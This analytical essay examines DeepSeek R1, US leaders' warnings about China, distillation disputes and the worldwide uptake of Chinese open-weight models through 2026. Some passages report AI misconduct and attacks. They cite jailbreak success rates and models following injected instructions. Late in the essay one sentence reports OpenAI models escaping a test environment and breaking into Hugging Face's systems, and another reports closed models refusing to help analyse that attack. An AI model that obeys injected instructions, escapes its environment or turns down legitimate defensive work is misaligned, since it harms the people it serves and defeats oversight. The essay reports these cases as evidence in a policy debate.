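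On Monday 27 January, Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, a record, and losses across the market came to nearly $1 trillion. In *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies to Ever Reach Profitability*, Lovely puts R1's price at about one twenty-seventh of o1's. NBC DFW reported that DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store that week.

People who had followed DeepSeek had less reason to be surprised, because the company had previewed its reasoning model in November and released V3 in December. The movement in share prices therefore had more to do with how little attention investors had paid than with what had changed in January. Amodei suspected that R1 became famous partly because users could read its reasoning, while OpenAI hid the reasoning of its own models.

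### Amodei's reading

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published two days after the market fell, Amodei called the drop in Nvidia's shares "baffling" and argued that R1 was much less interesting than V3. He wrote that R1 "essentially replicates" o1 and that several companies could do the same for the moment, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that a small amount of money still bought large gains. He expected this to end as companies began to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on this training.

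His main claim about V3 was that its low cost was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about four each year. Since V3 was also somewhat worse than the leading US models, he allowed another factor of two. A model like V3 should then cost about an eighth as much as a US model from a year before:

expected cost = cost of the older US model ÷ (4 × 2)

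Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $40 million, the formula predicts $5 million for V3, close to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported.

The result depends heavily on two numbers that Amodei guessed. If costs had fallen only threefold and V3 had been as good as Claude, the prediction would have been about $13 million, and DeepSeek would have been well ahead of the trend. Amodei was also defending his company against the idea that it had wasted its investors' money. But he was right that people were comparing one Chinese training run with the entire budgets of American companies. He cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, and guessed that the largest US developers had only two or three times as many.

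The new part, in his view, was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs, which he said had "never happened before" and was "geopolitically significant". Soon afterwards, he told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that this concerned him, but that people were "way overreacting".

A reader in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a forum discussion of Amodei's essay, found it strange that he had left out R1-Zero, which some researchers considered more important than R1. The complaint is reasonable because R1-Zero showed that a developer could produce strong reasoning without a large supply of human solutions, and DeepSeek explained how, which OpenAI had not done. The leading US companies may have already known this, but outsiders cannot check.

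Amodei concluded that R1 made export controls more important, because efficient methods would be worth even more to a country that also had millions of chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day, suggested nearly the opposite, that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently. Amodei had anticipated this argument, and thought DeepSeek had too many chips for a shortage to be the main reason for its innovations. His view is hard to reconcile with the DeepSeek founder's complaint that chip bans were the company's biggest problem, although a company can be short of chips and inventive for other reasons.

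Amodei wrote about China's standing more calmly than most commentators, calling many claims about DeepSeek's threat to US leadership "greatly overstated". If he had wanted only to frighten politicians, he would probably not have passed up such a good opportunity. But a company also has its own reasons to play down a cheap competitor to customers.

### OpenAI's submission to the White House

OpenAI was more alarmed. On 13 March 2025, Christopher Lehane (2025) sent the White House the company's proposals for a national AI plan, which open by quoting President Trump's order to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance". MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025) quotes the company's main conclusion: "DeepSeek shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing."

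This goes further than Altman's July 2024 phrase "far from guaranteed" and, apparently unlike his article, rests on a particular Chinese model. It was fair, judging by the models that people could use that day. The gap on Epoch AI's index had fallen from almost six points at the end of 2024 to three. But OpenAI had already announced o3, its next reasoning model, so it knew better than outsiders that the narrowing might not last. When it released o3 five weeks later, the gap grew to more than seven points.

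Altman does not appear to have cited DeepSeek's reasoning model in his December 2024 television interview, when few Americans had heard of the company. OpenAI cited DeepSeek after it became famous. The timing also suggests that OpenAI chose the example to persuade its audience, which people do whether or not they believe what they are arguing.

According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" and asked the government to consider banning DeepSeek's models. It argued that Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over users' data. That is a real concern for people who use DeepSeek's app, but much less so for those who run R1 on their own computers. China's legal power over DeepSeek also does not show that the state directed its research. DeepSeek's founder had funded its work from his hedge fund.

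OpenAI stood to gain from its requests. A ban would have removed a much cheaper competitor, and the company also wanted the government to confirm that it could train on copyrighted material. OpenAI's later release of an open-weight model is better evidence that DeepSeek had changed a decision at the company, though the decision was about products rather than China. Altman attributed the release partly to Chinese competition, and it cost OpenAI something because the company had been selling access to its models.

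### Which warnings did R1 support?

DeepSeek-R1 was consistent with Altman's claims that the US led and that its lead was not secure. OpenAI's o1 was still the better model overall, but DeepSeek, which had far less computing power than OpenAI, had come close to it within weeks.

His account of how America might lose its lead was less accurate. He had warned that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake the US. R1 came from a private company that spent about $6 million in total on its last two training runs, for V3 and R1. A successful investor could raise even the $1 billion that its chips were reportedly worth. R1 suggested that China could reach the frontier fastest with skilled engineers, published research and a known target, and it provided no evidence of a state-run race to AGI.

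DeepSeek-R1 does not flatly contradict Altman's prediction about openness. In *Who will control the future of AI?*, Altman (2024) wrote that authoritarian regimes would "keep a close hold on the technology's scientific, health, educational and other societal benefits" to strengthen their own power. This prediction concerns governments' control of AI's benefits, not companies' control of their models.

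R1 still fits Altman's prediction badly. DeepSeek published the model's weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. A hospital or university anywhere could run R1 without asking the Chinese government, which did not stop the release. Altman had described the democratic path as one that "opens access" to AI, but OpenAI kept its own best model closed in January 2025.

Amodei answered this kind of argument when he told Schneider that open weights were "mostly" a red herring. He doubted that a flash drive with a model on it would help anyone resist a dictatorship, because the power lies with whoever runs AI on the largest clusters of chips. On that view, China could give away its models and still keep most of the advantage. This is a good reason not to treat R1 as proof of good intentions, but it is not a good defense of the prediction about benefits, since an open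 model can be useful to a doctor or teacher even if it doesn't help bring down a government.

Altman had warned that authoritarian states would do things like demand user data and create new cyberweapons if they took the lead in AI, and Amodei feared military domination. R1 could not test either warning because China did not take the lead. It did reveal a danger that had little to do with which country was ahead. Amodei told Schneider that a DeepSeek model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests because it had no safeguards against giving out information about biological weapons, though he did not think it was dangerous yet. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 86% of harmful questions when users added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 12% for o1. An external filter lowered R1's rate to 4%, but people who download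 the weights don't get the filter.

### A forecast can come true without good grounds

R1's release doesn't show whether the people who gave the 2024 warnings had good reasons for them. Suppose two people said in July 2024 that the US might lose its lead. One had read DeepSeek's papers, and the other had read nothing but owned a company that built power plants and could profit from the warning. R1 made both look right, even though its release didn't depend on what either of them knew.

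A successful forecast is still some evidence that the forecaster was well informed, but how much depends on how easily a poorly informed person could have got it right. In this example, with invented numbers, each forecaster starts with a 50% chance of being well informed:

| Forecast | Chance of being right if well informed | Chance of being right if not | Chance that the forecaster was well informed, after the forecast comes true |
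|---|---|---|---|
| The US lead is not guaranteed | 98% | 95% | 51% |
| The US lead will shrink within a year | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Within two months of o1's release, a free Chinese model will match it in mathematics | 40% | 5% | 89% |

The last column is the first chance divided by the sum of both chances. When the safest forecast comes true, that is almost no evidence that its author understood the situation, and Altman's forecast was close to the safest. If he had written in July 2024 that Chinese developers would copy OpenAI's next major advance within months, R1 would be strong evidence that he understood the situation. He may well have believed this, since he presumably knew that o1 was coming, but he did not say so in his article.

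Amodei made a riskier guess in his January essay, that producing R1 from V3 had been "very cheap". DeepSeek did not publish the cost, $294,000, until September. His correct guess suggests that he understood how DeepSeek worked, but it doesn't confirm his views on what autocracies would do with powerful AI.

Whether the 2024 warnings were justified depends on what the leaders knew when they gave them. In July 2024 there was fairly good evidence of fast Chinese progress, including DeepSeek-V2 and its published design. A leader who relied on that evidence was justified even if R1 had never appeared, and R1's later release does not justify one who ignored it. Similarly, Altman reportedly claimed in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project", and a private Chinese company releasing a strong model seven years later does not make that claim any truer.

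### Did R1 depend on American models?

In late January 2025, news organizations reported that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, R1 would be weaker evidence of what Chinese developers could do alone. Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, can save a great deal of work, as DeepSeek showed with its own models. An Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters solved 47% of AIME math problems after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, while the same kind of model solved 73% after DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs instead.

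DeepSeek denied the accusation, telling *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It admitted that R1 had been indirectly exposed to those models' output through V3's base model, which learned from web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained a significant number of answers that OpenAI's models had written. DeepSeek says it did not include them on purpose.

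Several facts support DeepSeek's account of R1's reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought, so there was little for DeepSeek to copy unless it found a way around the restriction. The training data for V3's base model ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. As a check, DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to a small Alibaba mathematics model from August 2024, which was also too early to have been trained on o1's answers. The resulting model solved 22% of the problems in AIME 2024 and 18% in AIME 2025, compared with 8% and 5% for Alibaba's own finished version, which was not a reasoning model.

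That experiment shows that the method can produce reasoning without examples from o1, but not that it can reach R1's level without any help, since 22% is far below 80%. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 showed that its recipe was probably good enough without them.

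Kambhampati's doubt is that V3's base model may have been good enough for reinforcement learning to work partly because it had already been trained on answers from OpenAI's models that appeared on the web. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders can't measure how much this helped. Amodei, who said he had not looked closely at OpenAI's evidence, suggested checking whether the two companies' models share mannerisms. But a model could pick these up from the web as well as through deliberate copying.

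Each version of events would have different consequences:

| What DeepSeek may have done | What it would imply about independent Chinese capability |
|---|---|
| Deliberately trained R1 on o1's reasoning | DeepSeek could catch up quickly, but might fall behind if it lost access to US models |
| Deliberately used answers from older OpenAI chatbots | Some of the model's knowledge and style was borrowed, but its reasoning was DeepSeek's own work |
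| Took in AI-written text with the rest of the web | DeepSeek was about as independent as any developer that trains on web pages |

The public evidence best fits accidental exposure through the web, at least for R1's reasoning. The evidence is weaker for the rest of R1's training, because the denial reported in Scientific American covers only reasoning examples. Even deliberate copying would not explain V3's efficient design or its training with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek had to work out for itself.

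OpenAI's two complaints about DeepSeek are also in tension. The more R1 owed to OpenAI's outputs, the less it showed that China could close the gap unaided, and the more the US could protect its lead by policing accounts instead of building power plants. OpenAI could consistently believe both complaints, since a follower who copies can still narrow a lead, but the remedy depends on which complaint is more important.

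In 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil its models. The accusation is about later training, so it can't settle how DeepSeek made R1. If the accusation is true, some Chinese developers still found American outputs useful enough to take by fraud more than a year after R1. The crackdown that followed is a better test of whether Chinese models depended on those outputs than either side's statements. If they fall further behind after losing access, they probably did, although a worsening chip shortage could have the same effect.

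## Was worldwide use of Chinese open-weight models a different threat?

Worldwide use of Chinese open-weight models was a different threat from the ones American leaders stressed in 2024, and so far it has been mainly commercial. Since the summer of 2025, developers have downloaded Chinese open-weight models more than American ones, even though the best Chinese models were still months behind the US frontier. American companies lost some business and influence as a result. The evidence for more serious harms is weaker, and many users benefited from the models.

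### Why a second-best model can spread

A company that wants to sort customers' emails needs a model that does the job reliably, and a more capable one may cost more without doing it any better. With an open-weight model, the company can also run the model on its own machines, keep its data private and train the model further on its own documents. Cloud companies can all offer the same open-weight model, so they compete on price.

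Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an OpenRouter employee cited by 许 in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. OpenRouter is a service that passes programmers' requests on to many companies' models. The employee thought the newest open models were useful for all but the most complex tasks. In June 2026 the American start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive expected to save millions of dollars within months.

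### What the download counts measure

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most detailed count, covering about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

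This count is a poor measure of use because it treats every request for a model's files as a download. Automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves a million customers with it is counted once. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen family had as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The count also leaves out other download sites, such as China's ModelScope.

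Three sources put China first in downloads of open-weight models, but its share depends heavily on which models a researcher includes. It is 56% in Lambert and Brand's data. Hugging Face (2026) gives 41% for the past year, and notes that individuals and groups with no clear home country account for about half of downloads. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford analysis that found 17.1% for the year to August 2025, just ahead of the US at 15.8%.

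Derivatives, which developers make by training an existing model further, are a better sign of influence because someone has to choose a model and work on it. Lambert and Brand found that the share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. However, many derivatives have hardly any users, and some are spam.

Lambert and Brand also devised a score that allows for a model's size and age:

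score = the model's downloads *t* days after release ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, scored 20 after six months, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 1. Weak competition in its size class inflates the OpenAI model's score, but the result suggests that developers will readily use American open models when good ones exist.

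Newer American developers of open models remain far behind Qwen in total downloads. Lambert and Brand count about 56 million downloads for Nvidia, the Allen Institute for AI, IBM and other recent entrants between August 2025 and March 2026. Qwen, which had been available for longer, had 942 million in all. Nvidia led the newcomers with 31 million, and one of its models scored 11 on the same measure after two months.

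### Traffic, countries and money

OpenRouter's data measure usage rather than downloads, and they include closed models. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* reports that in July 2026 Chinese models handled about 58% of the tokens that US companies sent through the service, up from less than 10% in early 2025. The article by 许, also based on OpenRouter's data, gives a peak of 46%. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but both articles describe a steep rise.

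Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* covers all OpenRouter customers in the week to 22 November 2026. Of the 210 trillion tokens they used, 111 trillion went to the six Chinese models in the top nine and 19 trillion to the three American ones. The four most used models were all called "Flash", a name developers give to their faster, cheaper versions. One of these, from DeepSeek, handled almost a third of all traffic.

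Chinese models passed American ones at different times on different measures:

| Measure | When Chinese models moved ahead |
|---|---|
| Users' votes on the best open-weight model from each country | December 2024 |
| Total downloads of leading open-weight models | Late July 2025 |
| Tokens used by US companies on OpenRouter, closed models included | March 2026 |

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's figures exclude chat apps, cloud platforms and developers' direct sales. They would leave out a bank with an Anthropic contract but probably include a start-up looking for the cheapest model.

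Tokens also say little about money. Suppose Chinese models handle 58% of US companies' tokens and cost a fraction *p* of what the other models cost:

share of spending = 0.58 × *p* ÷ (0.58 × *p* + 0.42)

At prices 60% to 90% lower, Chinese models would account for 12% to 36% of spending. Yicai Global says that Chinese developers struggle to turn traffic into income because foreign models remain highly competitive for valuable tasks. 许 reports that Claude and ChatGPT were still the most used in mid-2026 on LaunchLemonade, a platform that offers AI agents to regulated industries, although Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had reached the top five.

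Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Its use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, but remained low in North America and Europe. The estimates start from anonymous data that Microsoft's products collect. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes adjusting such data for device access and phone use. The adjustment matters most where few people own a Windows computer, so the African figures are probably among the least certain.

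These numbers cover DeepSeek's free chatbot as well as its open weights, and the chatbot spreads for different reasons. Users don't need a credit card, and ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) notes that it was often popular where it was the default on Chinese phones. In Cuba, Belarus and Russia, where US services face restrictions, DeepSeek mostly filled a gap American companies had left.

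### What harm could this do?

Lindy's switch shows that American developers can lose customers to free Chinese models. They may have to lower their prices to keep others. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that if open models win, AI will become more like a commodity and OpenAI's and Anthropic's profits could suffer. That would harm national security only if lower profits slowed American research.

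In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China commission that advises Congress, Luong (2026) argues more broadly that wide use helps developers improve their models, which attracts more users, and that this process strengthens China's industry. The growth in derivative models fits this account. But when people run a model on their own computers, the Chinese developer receives no money or usage data and learns only from what users choose to publish.

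Dependence is a weaker worry for downloaded models than for most technology. China can stop exporting a mineral, but Alibaba can't take back a model that a hospital in Nairobi has already copied. The hospital would still depend on China for the next version. Hugging Face finds that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so if a developer stopped publishing, its users would soon have an ageing model. Alibaba already keeps some of its best models closed, including Qwen3-Max, according to Epoch AI's data. Users could switch suppliers, as Lindy did, if a good alternative existed.

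There is direct evidence of censorship and bias in Chinese models. Chinese rules require chatbots to refuse thousands of political questions. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing body, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did. A downloaded model still has what it learned in training, although skilled users can retrain it. The bias matters more for a student who asks about Taiwan than for a company that uses the model to write software.

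CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were far more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they were processing. A company that lets such a model handle its email risks having the model follow an attacker's instructions. Several governments have restricted DeepSeek over security, and Microsoft has banned its employees from using it. Part of that concern is about user data, which stays with the company if it runs the weights itself. Weak safeguards against misuse are a separate problem because they may harm people who never chose to use the model.

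Finally, Chinese models could become the standard that others build on. Hugging Face reports that developers are releasing them with explicit support for Chinese chips, which could help Huawei sell hardware abroad once it can make enough. But no open model has kept the lead for long so far. The French company Mistral had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, Meta's Llama led with 44% in August 2024, and Qwen had 69% in February 2026. Developers changed their preferred model twice in little more than two years, so they can probably change again.

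### The case that shared models are not a threat

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by 25 companies and organizations on 24 July, argues that open weights let universities, public bodies and small companies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and protect customers from being locked into one supplier. It compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The letter does not mention China, but Chinese open-weight models offer the same benefits.

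If a clinic uses Qwen to translate medical leaflets, its patients benefit and Americans lose at most a sale. Hugging Face adds that governments can adapt open models to their own languages and laws and run them on computers in their own countries, which makes those governments less dependent on any foreign power, including China.

This argument is strong for ordinary uses but weaker for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the signatories also have something to gain. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more companies run their own models. Users still benefit, though, and anyone who counts every download as a Chinese victory overlooks those benefits.

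### Did anyone foresee it in 2024?

Mark Zuckerberg came closest to describing this threat, although he presented it as an opportunity for Meta. On 23 July 2024, two days before Altman's article, he published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He predicted that open models would follow the same course as Linux, the free operating system that replaced closed rivals on most servers. He wrote that developers wanted to train models on their own data, control them, keep information private and pay less, and he estimated that running Meta's largest model cost about half as much as running GPT-4o. Companies gave much the same reasons two years later for choosing Chinese models.

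He expected Llama to become the standard. He worried that China would steal closed American models, not that Chinese companies might release open-weight models better than Meta's. DeepSeek did so five months later. By 2026 Meta had partly retreated from openness. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released that April, as available only through an API.

The third of Altman's four requests in July 2024 was for "commercial diplomacy", and there he wrote that making open models available to developers in other countries would strengthen the American position. This was good advice, but OpenAI took more than a year to follow it. Like R1, the billion downloads of free Chinese models fit badly with his prediction that authoritarian governments would hoard AI's benefits.

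Amodei's fear was about military superiority, and the worldwide use of these models is not evidence for or against it. But their spread makes his offer to share AI's benefits with allies less attractive, because allies can download good models for free.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes how the model's high scores and low price intensified a debate in Washington about restricting Chinese models. Reports emerged four days later that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The companies' open-weights letter followed that Friday. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, but Anthropic did not sign.

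Axios observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position. That works well for Nvidia, but less well for OpenAI, which earns most of its income from closed models. OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 to consider banning DeepSeek's models. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reported that when reporters pressed Greg Brockman about a ban on 23 July 2026, he replied that "having more models is a good thing" but did not openly oppose a ban.

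OpenAI softened its position even though Chinese models had become much more capable and popular in those 16 months. By then it had released its own open-weight models, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was publicly championing open weights. The company may have had good reasons to change its mind, but the change fits its commercial and political situation better than it fits the evidence about China.

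Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July, Amodei denied that the company had ever asked for one and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wrote that he mainly feared an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and that US businesses' use of Chinese models was irrelevant to this fear. He said the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

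His position was consistent with what he had written in 2024, and by taking it he passed up a chance to have the government remove some of his cheapest competitors. The measures he preferred would still help Anthropic. According to Quartz (2026), the company had told the Senate a month earlier that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation campaign against it.

Amodei and the signatories disagreed most about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Earlier that month, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack, Axios reports, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it used open models on its own machines. This is a good example of openness helping a defender. Amodei's counterexample was that a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus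 quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Both sides could be right, since software companies can release a fix within hours.

Zuckerberg argued on 28 July that wide access to very powerful AI would guard against a few companies and governments controlling it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Just Security proposed a middle course, in which any model, Chinese or American, could enter the US market only after passing tests for dangerous abilities. This rule would protect American customers but would not stop a criminal from downloading the weights elsewhere, which is also Amodei's objection to a ban. He concluded that testing would have to be global and include China, and thought China might agree because an engineered virus would threaten its people too.
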